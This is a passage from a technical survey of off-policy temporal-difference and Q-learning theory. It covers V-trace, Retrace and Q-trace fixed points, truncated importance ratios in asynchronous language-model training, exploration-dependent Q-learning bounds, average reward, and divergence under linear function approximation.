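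The fixed-point analysis may explain this. Without correction, tabular value estimates converge to the behavior policy's values. In the one-state example, that gives 5, while V-trace with ρ̄ = 1 converges to 8.33 and the target policy's true value is 9. The more the two policies differ, the more the correction matters.

Espeholt and colleagues also tried ρ̄ = 1, 10 and 100, and found that 1 worked best. This is consistent with the factor (ρ̄+1)², which equals 4, 121 and 10,201 for these values. The truncation error is also small when the learner is only slightly ahead of the actors. If the target policy in the example were (0.52, 0.48), V-trace with ρ̄ = 1 would converge to 5.10 instead of the true value, 5.20. But the theorem does not explain why multi-step targets should help, because its sample count is smallest at or near n = 1 in these examples.

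### Retrace, Tree-Backup and Q-trace

V-trace belongs to a family of methods that reduce the variance of importance sampling in different ways. Chen, Maguluri and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators*, analyzed several of its relatives together. These methods estimate Q^π, the values of state–action pairs, with the update

Q(S_k, A_k) ← Q(S_k, A_k) + α Σ_{i=k}^{k+n−1} γ^(i−k) (c_{k+1} … c_i) [ R_i + γρ_{i+1}Q(S_{i+1}, A_{i+1}) − Q(S_i, A_i) ].

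The ρ's determine the fixed point, and the c's determine how strongly later temporal differences affect earlier pairs. If every ρ is the true importance ratio, the fixed point is Q^π for any suitable choice of c. A designer can therefore choose c to reduce the variance without changing the fixed point, as three of the methods do. The table gives their constants in the one-state example with n = 10, leaving out p_min. The third column is the sum η with the largest value of c in place of c̄. The last column, which enters the sample complexity, is the square of the third divided by the fourth.

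| Method | c for each action | η | Contraction, 1 − β | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain importance sampling | the ratio | 199 | 0.65 | 93,500 |
| Q^π(λ), λ = 0.2 | λ | 1.2 | 0.12 | 100 |
| Tree-Backup, λ = 1 | λπ(a given s) | 4.6 | 0.18 | 650 |
| Retrace, λ = 1 | λ times the smaller of 1 and the ratio | 6.5 | 0.22 | 900 |

All three modified methods avoid the exponential factor. The analysis requires c to be no larger than ρ, so λ in Q^π(λ) can be at most the smallest importance ratio, which is 0.2 here. Chen and colleagues note that Retrace has converged faster than Tree-Backup in experiments. Retrace has the stronger contraction, but its overall factor in the bound is worse than Tree-Backup's in this example.

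Q-trace uses the same two truncation levels as V-trace but converges to a different limit. V-trace multiplies the whole temporal difference by ρ, so truncation only changes how much each action counts relative to the others. Q-trace multiplies only the estimate at the next step by ρ, so truncation removes part of the future value. With ρ̄ = 1 in the one-state example, the average ratio is 0.6, which lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.54. The limit for action 1 is then 1.98, while the correct value is 9.1. This truncation error of 7.1 is close to the paper's bound of 7.8. The advice to use ρ̄ = 1 in V-trace therefore does not apply to Q-trace.

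The paper also removes one factor of 1/(1−β) from the sample complexity. For a fixed target policy, the averaged operator is linear, and its matrix has nonnegative entries and rows that sum to at most β. Chen and colleagues show that this matrix contracts in a suitably weighted p-norm for every p, with nearly the same factor, even though off-policy it may not contract in the ordinary Euclidean norm. The weights are the stationary distribution of a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are at least as large as the matrix entries. Users don't need to know the weights, and the proof uses only a lower bound on them to convert the result back to the maximum norm.

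The squared weighted p-norm is smooth, so it can replace the Moreau envelope as the Lyapunov function, which removes the factor of 1/(1−β) due to smoothing. Chen and colleagues point out that this argument also improves the V-trace bound. With untruncated ratios and n = 1, the order falls from ρ̄²H⁵/(p_min³ε²) to ρ̄²H⁴/(p_min²ε²). Peng's 2026 theorem for one-step off-policy TD gives a lower order still, ϱH³/(p_minε²) + h*, where ϱ is the largest importance ratio.

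### Truncated ratios in current training systems

Asynchronous training is now common for large language models, for the same reason as in IMPALA. Generating long responses is slow, so systems generate and learn at the same time, training on responses from slightly older versions of the model. The actions are tokens, the pieces of text the model produces one at a time. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that old responses produce heavy-tailed importance weights, so a few responses dominate each update. The product of ratios in the one-state example behaves the same way.

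Several systems truncate ratios without using V-trace. *LlamaRL* (2025) names IMPALA as its closest predecessor and caps each token's ratio at a constant, with values between 2 and 10 working well. It applies the truncated ratio to the policy update. Its main configuration uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline instead of a learned value function, so the V-trace theorem does not apply to it. Truncation still biases the direction of the policy update.

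*Align and Filter* (Honari, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) does use V-trace, to estimate how good actions are under the learner's current policy from data that older policies generated. Unlike IMPALA, its algorithm applies V-trace once before each round of policy updates, which reduces computation. In simulated robotics tasks, the algorithm was more robust to outdated data than PPO, a standard policy-optimization method.

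In *COPC*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used V-trace as a baseline for training language models with three to four billion parameters. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, where the model could use tools, and seven question-answering benchmarks, where it could search for documents.

| Method | Mathematics | Search |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| V-trace | 45.4 | 37.8 |
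| AReaL, the best other baseline | 48.3 | 41.8 |
| COPC | 50.3 | 44.6 |

COPC combines two corrections. It ignores tokens with extreme ratios when updating the policy, and it multiplies temporal differences by ratios clipped above and below. Replacing the second correction with ordinary value targets lowered the scores to 48.1 and 40.8.

Hu and colleagues prove that the fixed point of these clipped targets is also the value function of another policy, whose action probabilities are proportional to the behavior policy's probabilities times the clipped ratios. Clipping from below gives extra weight to actions that the target policy avoids. Clipping the ratios in the one-state example to between 0.8 and 1.2 would give a limit of 6, closer to the behavior policy's 5 than to the correct 9.

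Truncating the ratios in a value target changes which policy the target evaluates, and more data cannot correct the error. This part of the tabular theory applies most directly to these systems, but its convergence rates do not. The theorem assumes a table, two fixed policies and γ < 1. These systems use neural networks, which can make off-policy learning diverge, and they change both policies throughout training. Hu and colleagues also set γ = 1 and rely on responses having a finite length. With γ = 1 the factor β is 1, so the theorem gives no rate.

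The ratios also have a less clear meaning than in the theorem. According to *Stale but Stable* (2026), the two policies in deployed systems differ partly because of outdated weights and partly because of numerical differences between the generation and training software. The ratios can therefore differ from 1 even when both programs use the same version of the model.

The arithmetic behind the advice on c̄ is still relevant to methods that multiply ratios over a long response. With γ = 1 and 1,000 tokens, raising c̄ from 1 to 1.01 increases η from 1,000 to about 2.1 million.

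## What changes when the assumptions do not hold?

The Q-learning bounds assume a fixed behavior policy, a discount factor below 1 and a separate table entry for every state–action pair. Working systems often meet none of these assumptions. Recent proofs for tabular Q-learning cover changing policies and average reward, but with worse constants or stronger assumptions. When a set of features or a neural network replaces the table, Q-learning can diverge, and the known guarantees are much weaker.

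### A policy that follows the table

Most Q-learning programs use their current estimates to choose actions. The usual rule, ε-greedy, takes the action with the largest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. From here on, ε is this exploration rate, not the target accuracy. Every update can change the policy, and therefore the visit probabilities in F̄ and the transition probabilities of the data.

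Part of the contraction argument still holds when the policy depends on the table. Q* is the fixed point of F̄ under any policy that tries every action and keeps returning to every state. F̄ may no longer shrink the distance between two arbitrary tables, because each table has its own visit probabilities, but it still shrinks the distance from any table to Q*. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) call this a pseudo-contraction in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*. It is enough for the drift inequality, which only compares the current table with Q*. Chen and Maguluri (2026) note in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* that the general theory allows the same relaxation if a fixed point exists.

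The visit probabilities are a bigger problem, because they can approach zero as the policy improves. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) gives an example with two states. In state 0, one action keeps the learner there and earns 1, and the other moves it to state 1 and earns nothing. State 1 always leads back to state 0. If the learner chooses to move with probability p, it spends a fraction p/(1+p) of its time in state 1, which is a third for p = 0.5 but only about 1% for p = 0.01. Earlier analyses avoided the problem by assuming a lower bound on the visit probabilities that holds for every policy.

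Nanda and Chen instead build exploration into the policy. In state s, their learner takes action a with probability

ε/A + (1−ε) exp(Q_k(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q_k(s, b)/τ),

where A is the number of actions. The exponential part is a softmax, which favors actions with larger estimates, and does so more strongly when the temperature τ is small. Their only assumption about the environment is that some policy makes the chain of states irreducible. The learner never has to use that policy, and the chain may be periodic. The assumption cannot be dropped. Without it, some state is out of reach from another, and a learner that starts in the second never corrects its estimates for the first.

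### The lazy chain

Nanda and Chen split the Markovian noise with a Poisson equation, as Haque and Maguluri did for a fixed policy. Because the chain may be periodic, they solve the equation using a lazy version of the chain, which stays put with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise moves as the original does. The lazy chain is used only in the proof. It has the same stationary distribution and always mixes, and half the expected sum of the noise along it solves the original equation. For the signal that switches sign at every step, the lazy version is a fair coin flip after one step, so the expected sum is the current sign y and the solution is y/2, as before.

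The Poisson solution now changes between steps because both the table and the policy change. With softmax, one update changes the policy by at most order αH/τ. An ε-greedy policy has no such limit, because it switches abruptly from one action to another when two estimates cross, however small the step size. The proof therefore requires τ > 0, and Nanda and Chen left a finite-sample analysis of exact ε-greedy as an open problem.

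For a small enough constant step size and every k ≥ 0, their theorem states

E‖Q_k − Q*‖² ≤ 3‖Q₀ − Q*‖²(1 − c₁α)^k + c₂α + c₃α² log⁴(c₄/α).

The last term comes from the policy changing and grows like 1/τ². For small α it is negligible compared with c₂α, so the number of samples needed grows as one over the square of the target error, up to logarithms, as it does for a fixed policy.

The dependence on exploration is much worse. Let λ = ε/A be the smallest probability the policy gives any action, and let r be a number of steps in which the lazy chain can get from any state to any other under the reference policy. The guaranteed minimum visit probability is proportional to λ^(r+1), and the leading term of the sample complexity is proportional to 1/λ^(4r+2). (The theorem prints c₁ with λ^r, but the lemma behind it and the sample complexity both imply λ^(r+1).)

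In the two-state MDP used throughout, r = 1, so lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the required number of samples by a million. A tenfold drop in p_min would multiply the fixed-policy Lyapunov bound by a thousand and the leading term of Peng's bound by ten. Much of the difference arises because the lemma underestimates visit probabilities. At ε = 0.1, its lower bound on the minimum visit probability is 0.0003, but the true minimum is at least 0.025 because each state is equally likely to come next under any policy.

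### What following the table costs and gains

Nanda and Chen tested the theory on a ring of 20 states with ten actions each and γ = 0.99. One action moves to the next state and earns 1, and the other nine stay put and earn nothing. The correct values are 100 for moving and 99 for staying, but the learner started with estimates of 90 for moving and 100 for staying. With ε = τ = 0.1, it therefore moved only about once in 100 steps at first, compared with once in ten for a learner that picked actions uniformly. Both learners converged, but the one that used its Q-table to choose actions was slower and varied more.

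In this ring, getting from a state to the one just behind it takes 19 moves, so r is at least 19 and the exponent 4r + 2 is at least 78. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 therefore multiplies the theorem's bound by at least 10⁷⁸.

In return for slower learning, the policy itself improves during the run. Nanda and Chen bound the mean-square gap between the learning policy's Q-function and Q* by

12γ²H² E‖Q_k − Q*‖² + 12ε²H⁴ + 3τ²ν²H²,

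where ν is the largest possible entropy of the action probabilities when the policy uses the usual softmax. The first term shrinks as the table improves, while the others remain as long as the learner explores. In the two-state MDP with ε = 0.1, a correct table and a very small τ, the remaining gap is 0.34, because the learner picks the worse action on 5% of its steps. The bound gives 35, more than any policy could lose there.

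In the experiments, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 likewise slowed convergence but left the final policy closer to optimal. The learner still converged with τ = 0 and ε = 0.1, which is exact ε-greedy, but did not converge when both were zero.

The look-back method can also handle a changing policy. Liu and colleagues compare the real trajectory with an imaginary one that keeps the policy from t steps earlier. A softmax policy changes little over that window, so the two stay close in distribution, and the imaginary one mixes in the usual way. With step sizes of order 1/k and a large enough leading constant, they obtain a mean-square error of order log(k)/k for tabular Q-learning, but they do not give explicit constants.

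### Letting exploration fade

A learner with a fixed ε keeps taking bad actions forever. Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) use regret to measure the lost reward in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*. At each step, they subtract the discounted reward the learner will collect from there on from the optimal value of the current state, then multiply the difference by 1−γ to get the loss. Regret is the sum of these losses over N steps. If it grows more slowly than N, the average loss per step tends to zero.

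This requires exploration to fade, which sends p_min to zero and the contraction factor to 1. Singh and colleagues prove a high-probability bound that tolerates both, as long as they happen slowly enough. For a pure softmax with temperature 1/(b log n) at step n and rewards between 0 and 1, the smallest action probability can shrink like 1/n^κ, where κ = bH. The table's error is then at most of order n^(3κ − 1/2), and the regret is at most of order

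N^(1/2 + 4κ) + N^(1 − bg/2),

where g is the smallest gap between the best action's value and that of a suboptimal one.

Increasing b reduces one term but increases the other, because the learner exploits sooner but explores less. In the two-state MDP, H = 10 and g = 0.5, so the best choice is b ≈ 0.0124, which gives a bound of about N^0.997. Halving the bound on the average loss would take roughly 10⁹⁷ times as many steps.

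Sometimes choosing an action uniformly at random, with a probability that slowly shrinks, removes this dependence on the gap. Singh and colleagues prove a regret bound as close to N^0.9 as desired. At that rate, halving the average loss takes about a thousand times as many steps. They describe their regret bounds as the first for Q-learning with an unmodified update. Methods that add a bonus for rarely tried actions reach √N, so they need only four times as many steps to halve the average loss. It is not known whether the algorithm's regret can actually grow as fast as N^0.9 or whether a better proof would give a lower rate. For bandit problems, which have a single state, ε-greedy achieves N^(2/3).

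### Average reward

Queues, factories and networks run without a natural end, and the people who manage them usually care about the long-run reward per step. Setting γ = 1 in the Bellman operator gives an operator T₁ for this problem, but T₁ is not a contraction in any norm. Adding a constant to every entry of Q adds the same constant to every entry of T₁(Q), so applying T₁ leaves the original and shifted tables equally far apart.

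The equation to solve also changes. The correct table Q now satisfies T₁(Q) − Q = r* in every entry, where r* is the best achievable average reward. Adding a constant to every entry of a solution gives another solution and does not affect which action looks best. Chen and Nanda (2025), in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, therefore measure error with the span seminorm, which is half the difference between the largest and smallest entries and is zero for a constant table.

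They assume that T₁ shrinks the span of the difference between any two tables by a factor β < 1. This holds if the next-state distributions of every two state–action pairs overlap, and β is then at most the largest total-variation distance between them. In the two-state MDP all pairs have the same next-state distribution, so β = 0. The assumption fails on the 20-state ring, where moving and staying lead to different states with certainty.

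### Why a common step size finds the wrong answer

Uneven visits do not change the fixed point of discounted Q-learning, because T(Q) − Q is zero there. With average reward, T₁(Q) − Q equals r* at a solution, and a common step size makes each entry grow at a rate proportional to p(s, a)r*, so frequently visited entries grow faster. The differences between entries stop changing only when p(s, a)(T₁(Q) − Q)(s, a) is the same for every pair, which is a different condition from T₁(Q) − Q = r*.

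The error can reverse a decision. Suppose that the behavior policy in the two-state MDP takes each action half the time in state 1, but in state 2 takes action 2, the better action, only 10% of the time. The table below gives the solutions of the two equations, each shifted so that the best values in the two states average zero.

| State, action | Visit probability | Correct value | Limit with a common step size |
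|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 1, 2 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.64 |
| 2, 1 | 0.45 | −0.75 | −0.36 |
| 2, 2 | 0.05 | −0.25 | −2.71 |

The learner concludes that action 1 is better in state 2, although it earns nothing there. Following the table would earn 0.5 per step instead of 0.75. Chen and Nanda prove that Q-learning with a suitable common step size converges to this kind of wrong limit, with a mean-square error of order 1/k up to logarithms. (Their proposition excludes only the case of equal visits, but the two equations also agree if r* = 0. A user who knew r* could subtract it from every reward.)

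Step sizes based on visit counts correct the problem. Chen and Nanda use α/(N_k(s, a) + h), where N_k(s, a) is the number of visits to the pair so far. Since N_k(s, a) is close to p(s, a)k, a pair that comes up once in 20 steps has a step size of about 20α/k on each visit. This averages to α/k per step, the same as for every other pair. The counts act as estimated importance weights, and the averaged operator is T₁.

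With these step sizes, the mean-square span error is of order 1/k, up to logarithms, if α exceeds 2/(1−β). This threshold does not involve p_min and equals 2 in the two-state MDP, whereas the discounted theorem with a common step size needed α above 80. The visits still affect the constants, since the sample complexity is of order (SA)³/(p_min²(1−β)⁵) divided by the square of the target error. With equal visits this grows like (SA)⁵, and Chen and Nanda do not expect it to be the best possible.

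In Chen and Nanda's proof, each step size depends on the whole history, so the data chain has to include the visit frequencies. These settle only at a rate of 1/√k, so the proof cannot use mixing in the usual way. The table also has no fixed bound, but Chen and Nanda show that its span grows at most like log k. They then replace the current visit counts with older ones and use a concentration inequality to bound how far those counts are from their expected values. The Lyapunov function is again a Moreau envelope, now of the squared span.

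The table itself can still drift. For example, with one state, one action and a reward of 1, its only entry grows like α log k. Subtracting the midpoint between the largest and smallest entries from every entry after each update stops the drift, and the table then converges to one solution at the same rate.

The result is hard to extend to more general MDPs without a simulator. If every deterministic policy leads to a single recurring set of states, then, after a standard transformation that removes periodicity, the operator that looks several steps ahead contracts the span. But nobody has a suitable way to estimate that operator from a single trajectory.

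### Linear features on-policy

A table learns nothing about one state from visits to another. Linear function approximation shares information by describing each state with a short list of numbers, its feature vector x(s), and estimating its value as x(s)ᵀw. The learner stores only the weights w, and TD(0) becomes

w ← w + α [ r + γx(s′)ᵀw − x(s)ᵀw ] x(s).

On-policy, the Euclidean Lyapunov argument still works. Let w* be weights at which the expected update is zero, and let e(s) = x(s)ᵀ(w − w*) be the difference in estimated values. The inner product of w − w* with the expected update is

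Σ_s d(s) e(s) [ γ(Pe)(s) − e(s) ] ≤ −(1−γ) Σ_s d(s)e(s)²,

because averaging over next states cannot increase a sum of squares weighted by the stationary distribution d. The weights therefore move towards w* on average.

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 that the weights converge with probability 1 and that the limit's error, in the norm weighted by d, is at most H times the smallest error the features allow. In *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2018), Bhandari, Russo and Singal derived explicit finite-time bounds, mostly by following the standard analysis of stochastic gradient descent. Their results extend to TD(λ) and to Q-learning for optimal stopping, where the only decision is when to stop.

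Most such rates require linearly independent features. If two features are identical, only the sum of their weights affects the values, so infinitely many weight vectors give the same values, and the distance to any particular one need not shrink. *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the distance to the set of solutions. It proves the first mean-square rates for unmodified linear TD(λ) with arbitrary features, for both discounted and average reward.

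### How learning can diverge

Off-policy, the weighting no longer matches the policy, and the weights can grow without limit. Take again the two states that both move to state 1, with γ = 0.9 and equal updates in both. Let all rewards be zero, and estimate the values as V(1) = 2w and V(2) = w, so that w = 0 is exactly right. Both targets are 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. The temporal differences are −0.2w in state 1 and 0.8w in state 2, and multiplying them by the features 2 and 1 gives a total update of

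α(2 × (−0.2w) + 0.8w) = 0.4αw.

With α = 0.1, w grows by 4% at each step and is 50 times as large after 100 steps. Each update at state 2 raises w toward the larger estimate at state 1, which raises that estimate by twice as much. A smaller step size only slows the growth. No Lyapunov function could prove convergence, because the expected update points away from the solution.

In this example, removing off-policy data, bootstrapping or function approximation stops the growth. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination of all three the deadly triad.

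| Method, with α = 0.1 | Change per step |
|---|---|
| All three together | w grows by 4% |
| On-policy data, all from state 1 | w shrinks by 4% |
| Complete returns instead of bootstrapping | w halves |
| Separate table entries | largest error shrinks by 1% |

The contraction argument fails because the features cannot represent the targets, which are 1.8w for both states. The learner can only approximate them, and the approximation can increase the maximum-norm error by more than discounting reduces it. With on-policy sampling, the Bellman operator shrinks distances between value functions in a weighted Euclidean norm, and the approximation does not increase distances in that same norm.

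### Linear Q-learning reaches a bounded set

Q-learning is off-policy by design, and researchers long believed that its linear version could diverge. In 2024 Sean Meyn proved that the weight vector w eventually stays within a fixed bound if the learner follows a suitable softmax policy. Liu and colleagues added a rate by showing that, for a small enough exploration rate ε and suitable step sizes, the expected squared length of w after t steps is at most a constant B plus a term that shrinks with t.

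Their policy mixes a uniform choice with a softmax whose temperature rises in proportion to the length of w. Scaling up large weights therefore leaves the policy unchanged, and this keeps the expected update Lipschitz. The softmax must also be sharp. The learner then mostly takes the actions that the maximum selects, so the data are nearly on-policy, and the expected update h(w) satisfies

⟨w, h(w)⟩ ≤ −c‖w‖₂² + C‖w‖₂

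for some positive constants c and C. It pulls the weights back whenever their length exceeds C/c.

This result is much weaker than convergence to Q*. The constant B does not vanish as the step size shrinks, and the bound does not limit the error of the estimated values. The result also does not cover a fixed behavior policy. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard even when Q* is exactly linear in the given features, so a stronger general result may not be achievable efficiently.

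They also ran the algorithm on a version of Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem designed to make such methods diverge. The weights stayed bounded in ten runs of 1,500 steps. But as they describe the problem, every action leads to state 7, so after the first step all data come from that state under any policy. The test therefore lacks the mismatch in state visits that causes the growth in the example above.

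### Target networks and truncation

Many analyses change the algorithm to stabilize linear Q-learning. One such change is to add a target network, an older copy of the weights, w̄, that the learner uses to compute targets and refreshes occasionally. Between refreshes the targets are fixed, so the learner solves an ordinary regression problem, and its weights cannot diverge if the step size is small enough.

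The sequence of refreshed copies still can. In the one-weight example, the best fit to two targets of 1.8w̄ with features 2 and 1 is

w = 1.8w̄ × (2 + 1)/(2² + 1²) = 1.08w̄,

so the weight grows by 8% at every refresh.

Truncation limits the growth by clipping the estimates inside the targets to the range of possible true values. If the user knows only that rewards lie between −1 and 1, that range is −10 to 10. Starting from w = 1, the weight grows for 21 refreshes, after which the clipped targets equal 9 and the weight stays at 5.4. Truncation has prevented divergence, but the learner estimates the two values as 10.8 and 5.4 when both are zero.

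Zaiwei Chen, John-Paul Clarke and Siva Theja Maguluri combined the two changes in 2023 and proved a finite-sample bound for a single trajectory from a fixed behavior policy. As usual, the number of samples needed to reduce the sampling error to ε grows as 1/ε². The bound also includes an error that depends on how well the features can represent one-step targets, and more data do not reduce it. In the example this error is large, even though the features represent the correct values exactly.

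### Deep networks

Most steps of the Lyapunov proof have no counterpart for a deep Q-network, which learns its own features. The proof starts from an averaged operator that contracts towards a known solution in a known norm. For a general deep network, there is no known norm on the weights in which the expected Q-learning update contracts. Many different weights also produce the same outputs, so the distance to a single solution doesn't meaningfully measure error. The Moreau envelope does not help, because it only smooths an existing contraction norm.

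The bound on how far the estimate moves during the look-back window fails too, because it requires the update to grow at most linearly with the estimate. Suppose a network computes a value by multiplying an input by two weights, u and v. The temporal difference contains uv, and the update to u multiplies that difference by v. With zero rewards, doubling both weights makes the update eight times as large.

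The assumptions about the data do not carry over directly to deep Q-learning either. Every rate for a table depends on p_min, but most possible states will never appear in the training data of a network that takes images as input, and the network has to generalize to them from other states. Deep Q-learning also usually draws its samples from a replay buffer of old transitions. Including the buffer in the Markov chain would keep the chain finite, but its mixing time would be at least about as long as old data stay in the buffer. The proofs for changing policies do not cover ε-greedy, the usual exploration rule, even for tables.

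Liu and colleagues survey finite-sample results for Q-learning with neural networks and point out that all of them change the algorithm or add strong assumptions. Some require the behavior policy to be close to optimal. Others assume Bellman completeness, which means that the model can represent the one-step target of any function it can represent. Even the one-weight example violates this, since no choice of w gives both states the value 1.8.
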